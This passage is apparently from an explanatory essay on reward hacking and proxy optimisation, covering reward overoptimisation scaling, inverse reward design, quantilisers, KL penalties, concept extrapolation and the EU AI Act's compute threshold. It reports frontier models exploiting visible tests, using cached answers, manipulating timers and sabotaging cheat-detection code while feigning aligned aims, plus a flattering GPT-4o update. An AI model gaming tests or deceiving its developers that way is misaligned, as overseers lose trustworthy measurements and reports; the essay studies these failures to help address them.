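Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports their result and studies how the peak depends on the amount of data. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion, and the proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

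In their mathematical model, the true gain can't exceed σ√(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*))). Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence can't raise this limit unless the developer also collects more comparisons.

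In the experiments, the highest gold reward rose slowly with more data. It grew roughly in line with the square root of log *M*, which rises by only about 40% as the number of comparisons, *M*, goes from 600 to 300,000. A simple logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues tested only ways of selecting or reweighting replies from a fixed model, and their gold reward again came from a model rather than a person.

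### Reward hacking in frontier models

More capable models have more ways to raise a score, because they can run programs and edit files. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of problems with evaluating language models, describes cases METR reported in which leading models exploited tests they could see, used cached answers or manipulated the timer that measured their speed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) was designed to measure such behaviour in multi-step tasks that use software tools, and cites METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 hacked rewards during an evaluation.

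One comparison suggests that reinforcement learning makes exploiting loopholes more common. DeepSeek relied much more on reinforcement learning to train R1-Zero than to train the closely related V3. On a tool-use benchmark, V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, according to the review *EvalSafetyGap*. *EvalSafetyGap* treats this as suggestive evidence about one family of models and does not infer a general trend. Both models date from around the start of 2025, but METR still found the problem in 2026 when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

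These models cheated mostly in tests, where their scores were no longer used to train them. They most likely did so because training had rewarded similar tricks. METR concluded in August 2026 that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

Learning to cheat may also change a model's behaviour more widely. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other situations, sometimes pretending to share its developers' aims or sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. When researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but much of the other misbehaviour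 went away.

The researchers deliberately taught the model to cheat, so the experiment shows what can happen rather than how often. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also cites experiments from 2025 in which training on low-stakes cheating led to new kinds of cheating and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour.

### Can a system hack the reward that defines its goal?

In a boat-racing video game that Skalse and colleagues mention, an AI agent went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. People usually call this reward hacking. But if having a goal just means maximising reward, as the reward hypothesis holds, the agent pursued its goal very well, and the designers seem to be blaming it for following the only rule they gave it.

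Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability gives this view some support because it is symmetric. If a proxy is hackable with respect to the true reward, the true reward is also hackable with respect to the proxy, so the two reward functions alone don't show which is the true one. Sometimes the score is the goal. A chess player who wins by an ugly trick has still won, because the rules define winning. And if designers can call any result they dislike a hack, they can never be wrong about what counts as one.

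After seeing the boat go round in circles, however, the designers would presumably change the reward and say that they had corrected a mistake. That makes sense only if their goal was something other than the reward. They already wanted the boat to finish the race when they wrote the reward, and anyone who knew it was a racing game could have worked that out.

Both sides can be right about the boat, which did well by its reward but badly by its designers' standard. "Hacking" describes this mismatch and need not imply that the agent did anything wrong. The worry about hindsight is more serious. Designers can answer it by saying in advance what would count as a hack, as Laidlaw and colleagues do by comparing the result with a reference policy. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly recommends that evaluators state the rule by which they judge something an exploit, and whether the behaviour continues once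 they close the loophole.

It is harder to claim that the reward is the only rule for language models, because developers also instruct them in words. If a developer asks a model to repair a program and it rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes, it has disobeyed her even if the tests supply the reward. Anthropic's experiment suggests that this difference matters in practice, because cheating that the instructions allowed had milder effects on the model's other behaviour than cheating they did not allow.

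### Proxies that held up

Optimisation doesn't always ruin a proxy. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed rewards for nine settings on purpose and found reward hacking in five of them. In the other four, a reward that was known to be wrong caused no hacking. The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues show the same proxy failing and succeeding, depending on how far the system could move from its reference policy. The table gives the true reward in four of their settings, with higher numbers being better:

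| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy, no limit | Proxy, best limit | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |

Every proxy led to a worse result than the reference policy when optimised without a limit, and to a better result when the system was kept close to that policy. In the traffic and insulin simulations, the limited proxy achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, compared with only about 21% in the pandemic simulation. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of some decisions, and keeping the system close to the reference policy couldn't correct for that omission.

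In the insulin simulation, limiting how much the patient's condition could change improved on the reference policy, but limiting how much each action could change did not. Developers usually apply the KL penalty to chatbots in the second way. It failed in the simulation because doses only slightly smaller than usual could still let a patient's blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range.

These results are somewhat better than developers could expect in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried many strengths for each limit and reported the one that gave the most true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way. She could calculate one from their theory, but she would need to know the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and estimating that also requires some measurement of the true reward.

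She can also replace the proxy during optimisation by collecting new ratings of the model's latest replies and training a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that splitting the same distance into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, should add β*d* log *k* to the gold reward, so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. They hadn't tested this, and they expected the formula to fail when the rounds became very short. New ratings also wouldn't correct mistakes that the raters keep making. If raters still don't check whether a linked page supports the answer, each new reward model will learn the same weakness.

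## Using a proxy as evidence

Collecting new ratings corrects a proxy after it has failed. A developer can also design a system that does not treat its reward as the whole goal. The programmers of the boat-racing game gave points for bonus items because they thought this would lead to good racing. A system that used the points as evidence of what the programmers wanted might have stayed on the course.

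### Inferring what the designer meant

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as "an observation about the intended reward, rather than the definition". In its example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot, Rob, that has to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so she writes a reward that favours dirt over grass, without considering that Rob might meet lava.

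Their method assumes that Alice's reward works fairly well in the settings she had in mind. Rob's program starts with a list of candidates for what she really wants, each with a probability, and does the following for each one:

1. It works out how a robot that followed Alice's stated reward would behave in the training settings.
2. It scores that behaviour by the candidate. Call this score *S*.
3. It takes the chance that a designer with this goal would have written Alice's reward to be proportional to e^(β*S*), and updates the candidate's probability by Bayes' rule.

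β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. If β is 0, her reward gives no information about her goal. In the program's calculation, a larger β means fewer expected mistakes.

Suppose the training yard has a dirt path of six squares and a shortcut across four squares of grass. Alice's reward is −1 for each dirt square and −2 for each grass square. The path scores −6 and the grass −8, so a robot that follows her reward takes the path. Rob's program considers four candidates, which start out equally likely:

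| Candidate | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Path's score | Grass route's score | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava is like dirt | −1 | −2 | −1 | −6 | −8 | 32% |
| Lava is deadly | −1 | −2 | −100 | −6 | −8 | 32% |
| Lava is precious | −1 | −2 | +98 | −6 | −8 | 32% |
| Grass is like dirt | −1 | −1 | −1 | −6 | −4 | 4% |

Let β be 1, and suppose that half the rewards Alice could have written would send the robot along the path and half across the grass. For the first three candidates, the path is better by two points, so the probability that a designer with that goal would write a reward that sends the robot along the path is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. For the last candidate, the probability is 12%. Bayes' rule then gives the final column.

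Alice's reward is good evidence that she minds Rob crossing the lawn, because she would probably have written a different one if she didn't. It isn't evidence of her views on lava, because the yard had no lava, so no value she gave it could have changed what happened there.

Rob comes to a field where the direct route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses eight squares of dirt. Alice's code happens to score lava like dirt, so a robot that followed it literally would walk into the lava. A robot that averaged the four candidates would do the same, because the average value of lava is also −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot choose the route with the better worst case. The worst case is −103 for the direct route and −8 for the detour, so Rob takes the detour.

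Because of this caution, Rob would walk round the strange square even if it were worth 98 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would likewise avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expect the main solution to be asking the designer further questions.

The researchers tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots using the method reliably avoided the lava when they had a separate signal for each kind of terrain. They did about as well with 50 raw sensor readings per square, as long as the stated reward used those readings directly. They did worse when the stated reward relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The program then had to infer a reward based on the raw readings that would explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, and estimate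 how uncertain that reward was. The researchers chose the stated rewards themselves or at random, so the results don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes.

### What the inference takes for granted

The method can't be expected to work unless the list of candidates includes the true reward or something close to it. Suppose Alice cares about her flower beds, and Rob's camera can't tell flowers from grass. None of the candidates can value flowers differently from grass, so Rob will trample the flowers however carefully he weighs the list. His program won't report a problem, because the probabilities of the candidates add up to 100% even when all of them are wrong.

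A critic can also object that Alice has only moved the specification elsewhere. Somebody still has to write the list of candidates, their starting probabilities, the value of β and the formula for Alice's mistakes, and Rob takes all of these as given. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their simple error model also makes assumptions, such as that a designer's mistakes are independent. If Alice habitually forgets about damage to plants, her rewards for ten gardens will share that mistake, but the program will count them as ten independent pieces of evidence.

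Even the worst-case rule depends on a hidden choice, which is to give dirt a value of −1 in all four candidates. Without that shared value, we couldn't compare their scores. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several fixed points of this kind and found that the choice substantially affected the results.

The critic is right that the method still needs a specification, but an error in this specification may do less damage than an error in a reward that Rob follows literally. If the programmer had set β at 0.1 instead of 1, the last candidate would have had a probability of 21% instead of 4%, but the three values for lava would still have been equally likely, and Rob would still have taken the detour.

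Later researchers looked for more evidence from the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues have the designer choose between reward functions, and their program picks the comparisons that should reveal most about her goal. They report much better results in test environments than with the original method. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats each reward as an observation. If one of Alice's environments had contained lava, Rob could have learned what he needed to know from her reward for it.

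More recent work still treats the stated reward only as evidence of the true one, but doesn't always try to infer the true one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the true reward as unknown to the agent and the stated one as an approximation of it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives less weight to a reward wherever both the model and the people who rate it are uncertain. This should help with lava, since both would presumably be uncertain about it, but it would do little about the dead links, because the raters who approved them had no doubts.

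### Optimising less

A developer who can't improve her proxy can still limit how hard a system pursues it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced such a proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher there. Its example of the danger of pursuing a proxy too hard is a system told to make money on the stock market, whose goal ignores whether it causes a crash.

Taylor's *quantiliser* starts from a set of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the trades that human traders make, each with its usual frequency. It ranks them by the proxy, keeps, for example, the top tenth, and picks one of those at random in proportion to their usual frequencies. Each action it keeps becomes ten times as likely as before. So if one human trade in a million causes a crash, at most one in 100,000 of the quantiliser's trades will. If the highest-scoring trade causes a crash, a maximiser would cause one every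 time.

The expected harm from a quantiliser that keeps a share *q* of the actions is at most 1/*q* times that of the original set. The bound holds however the proxy's errors arise and for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of.

The price is a smaller gain. In the earlier example of a thousand answers, each answer's score was its value plus an error of the same typical size, and the top scorer had an expected value of about 2.3. The table compares that choice with quantilisers that keep different shares. Its last column applies the guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues proved for true reward, and gives the lowest expected value possible for any proxy that has the same correlation with value (about 0.71) and normally distributed scores:

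| What the developer keeps | Expected value with random errors | A disaster becomes at most | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | no more likely | 0 |
| Top half | 0.6 | 2 times as likely | 0.1 |
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 10 times as likely | −0.5 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 100 times as likely | −6 |
| Highest of 1,000 | 2.3 | 1,000 times as likely | −18 |

If the errors are random, a developer who keeps the top tenth instead of choosing the highest score loses about half the possible gain. If she knows only the correlation, keeping the top half is the only selection in the table certain to do better than picking at random.

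A quantiliser protects people much better from rare disasters than from common faults. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's ordinary replies contain dead links, and raters like those replies. A quantiliser that keeps the top tenth of replies could then include dead links in up to half of its own. The protection also weakens if the system makes many choices in a row. A disaster that takes three unlikely steps could become 1,000 times as likely, because each step could become ten times as likely. If only one action in a million would solve a problem, the same quantiliser will almost never choose it.

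Chatbot developers more often penalise the model for departing from a reference policy. With a KL penalty, they train the model to maximise its proxy score minus λ times its KL divergence from that policy, where λ is a number they choose. The ideal result is the reference policy with each reply's probability multiplied by e^(score/λ), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose one reply in a million contains a string that mistakenly earns it 20 points, and every other reply scores 0. If λ is 4, the faulty reply becomes about 150 times as common, or roughly one reply in 6,700. If λ is 1, it makes up 99.8% of all replies. The larger λ also limits improvement. A reply that deserves a score two points higher than another becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to it when λ is 1, but only 1.6 times as likely when λ is 4.

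So a KL penalty gives no firm protection against a fault unless the developer knows how large the proxy's errors can be. The penalty limits the average departure from the original model, whereas a quantiliser limits the departure for each action. In the earlier example, training made a faulty reply a thousand times as common at a KL divergence of only 0.006. A quantiliser that keeps the top tenth has a KL divergence of 2.3, but it could make that reply at most ten times as common.

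Both methods also depend on a good starting point. If the traders or the original chatbot already do a lot of harm, staying close to them is not safe.

### When features come apart

In another experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot had two sensors that gave the same reading for every square in training. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. Alice could have based her reward on either sensor, so the robot went to a square that both sensors registered as the target.

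Stuart Armstrong has worked on a general version of this problem. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes an AI system whose reward depends on pictures of people. In the training pictures, everyone who smiles has the word "happy" written across them, and everyone else has "sad". The system then learns to change the writing, so it can produce a sad face labelled "happy". Its training didn't determine whether such a picture deserves a reward.

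Armstrong calls this breakdown *model splintering* and the task of carrying a goal across it *concept extrapolation*. The system should detect that two features that occurred together in training no longer do, list the goals that fit its training equally well, and then ask people which one they meant or act cautiously until it finds out. An agent trained on the video game CoinRun neither asked nor acted cautiously. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and when researchers moved it, the agent still ran to the right instead of going to the coin.

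A picture has hundreds of features that might not always appear together, down to the curve of a lip, and the system can't ask about all of them. Armstrong suggests looking at new, unlabelled examples. If they include many smiling faces with the word "sad" on them, the system has to choose whether the reward refers to the smile or the word. If the two halves of a smile always appear together, it doesn't matter which half the reward refers to.

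When the system can't ask, Armstrong suggests combining the candidates so that each has diminishing returns, for example by adding their logarithms. Suppose the system has 100 hours, and each hour it can produce either one picture of a smiling face or ten pictures of the word "happy". If it added up the pictures, it would produce 1,000 pictures of the word and no faces. If it adds the logarithms, it does best by spending 50 hours on each, which gives 50 faces and 500 words. It spends half its time on something nobody wanted, but it still pursues the real goal.

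This fails when the candidate goals are exact opposites, because no compromise satisfies both. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, pointed out that the world always contains something new, if only because the record of Bitcoin transactions keeps getting longer. The past behaviour of someone who wants a high bank balance is also consistent with wanting a low one once that record reaches a certain length.

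Armstrong replied that a system should ignore such reversals unless there is some evidence for them, just as we ignore the theory that emeralds will turn blue next Tuesday. That is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about which changes matter to people. He said that human judgement is very clear about this, which implies that somebody has to supply it. His theorem with Mindermann led to the same conclusion.

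People do extend concepts successfully. Armstrong mentions that campaigners extended "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although the men who wrote those words did not intend this. Sometimes a concept has more than one successor. Our old idea of heat led both to the physicist's temperature and to the study of how hot things feel, and someone choosing a bath may care more about the feeling. Armstrong thinks only experiments can show how well machines will extend concepts. At the time of the interview, his company had published a test based on the happy and sad faces but had not yet published its method for passing it.

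### A threshold that companies can contest

Lawmakers face a similar choice when they write a measure into a rule. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the European Union's AI law regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the law also considers the amount of computation used to train a model.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's text as it stood on 30 July 2026. A model with "high impact capabilities" carries "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as testing for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. Regulators presume that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The amendments of July 2026 left this threshold unchanged. It is in Article 51, and the amending act on EUR-Lex skips from Article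 50 to Article 56.

A company whose model passes the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. With its notification, it may argue that the model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but the burden of proof is on the company. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, along with anything else that affects its capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

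So computation is evidence of capability under the Act. A simpler law could have defined a high-impact model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations. A company's proof that its model was weak would then have been irrelevant.

A fixed definition gives companies more certainty than a presumption does. The number of operations used in training is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word fragments in the training text. A company planning a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments can therefore calculate in advance that it will need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Under a fixed definition, it would know that the extra duties could never apply to that model. Under the Act, it has to allow for the possibility that the Commission will designate the model anyway. The presumption still keeps much of the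 benefit, because a company over the threshold knows that the duties will apply unless it can persuade the Commission otherwise. It may even have to notify the Commission before training ends, according to the law firm Freshfields. That would be impossible with a measure that required a finished model.

A fixed definition is also easier to game. A company could stop training just below the threshold, or find ways to get more capability from each operation, and regulators would have no legal way to respond. The power to designate smaller models removes much of the incentive to do this. But the right to contest a classification gives companies another way to game the rule, because the company supplies the arguments and can choose tests on which its model does badly.

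Whether letting companies contest a model's classification reduces errors depends on how good the Commission's decisions are. Suppose 40 models exceed the threshold, of which 10 lack high-impact capabilities, and 5 models below it have them. A fixed definition gets 15 models wrong. If companies can contest, suppose the Commission correctly exempts 6 of the 10, wrongly exempts 3 of the other 30, and designates 3 of the 5 smaller models, leaving 9 errors. If companies' lawyers got 10 of the 30 exempted instead of 3, there would be 16 errors, one more than under the fixed definition. Putting the burden of proof on companies makes that less likely, and wrongly exempting a dangerous model is usually worse than requiring unnecessary paperwork for a harmless one.

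The Commission can also change the threshold, which matters because the same number of operations produces more capability as methods improve, but it has been slow to do so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. Case-by-case challenges to classifications can correct a few mistakes,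 but they are a poor substitute for updating a threshold that has become wrong for most models.

### What makes correction possible

A proxy can serve as evidence only if someone has said what it is evidence of. Rob's program can infer what Alice meant because it represents her possible goals separately from the reward she wrote. The AI Act also names capabilities separately from computation, but it is less clear about what a company has to disprove. The Act refers to arguments that a model presents no systemic risk, while Freshfields describes arguments that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The difference matters to a company with a very capable model and excellent safeguards, which might be able to make the first argument but not the second.

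Using a proxy as evidence also requires a way for new information to change the verdict. Alice can answer a question, and the Commission can accept an argument or move the threshold. A quantiliser has no comparable way to correct its proxy. If the proxy favours dead links, the quantiliser will keep favouring them until a developer intervenes, so the method only limits the damage in the meantime. The same is true of a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

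Finally, the correction has to come from something that a high score on the proxy can't influence. Suppose Rob's developers let him ask Alice about lava, then reward him whenever she says she is happy with his route. He may learn to phrase his questions so that she says yes, and the developers will then learn less from her answers about what she wants. User approval had the same weakness when OpenAI tried out its flattering GPT-4o update on users. The expert testers who thought the model felt slightly off were better placed to correct it, because nobody had trained the model to please them.
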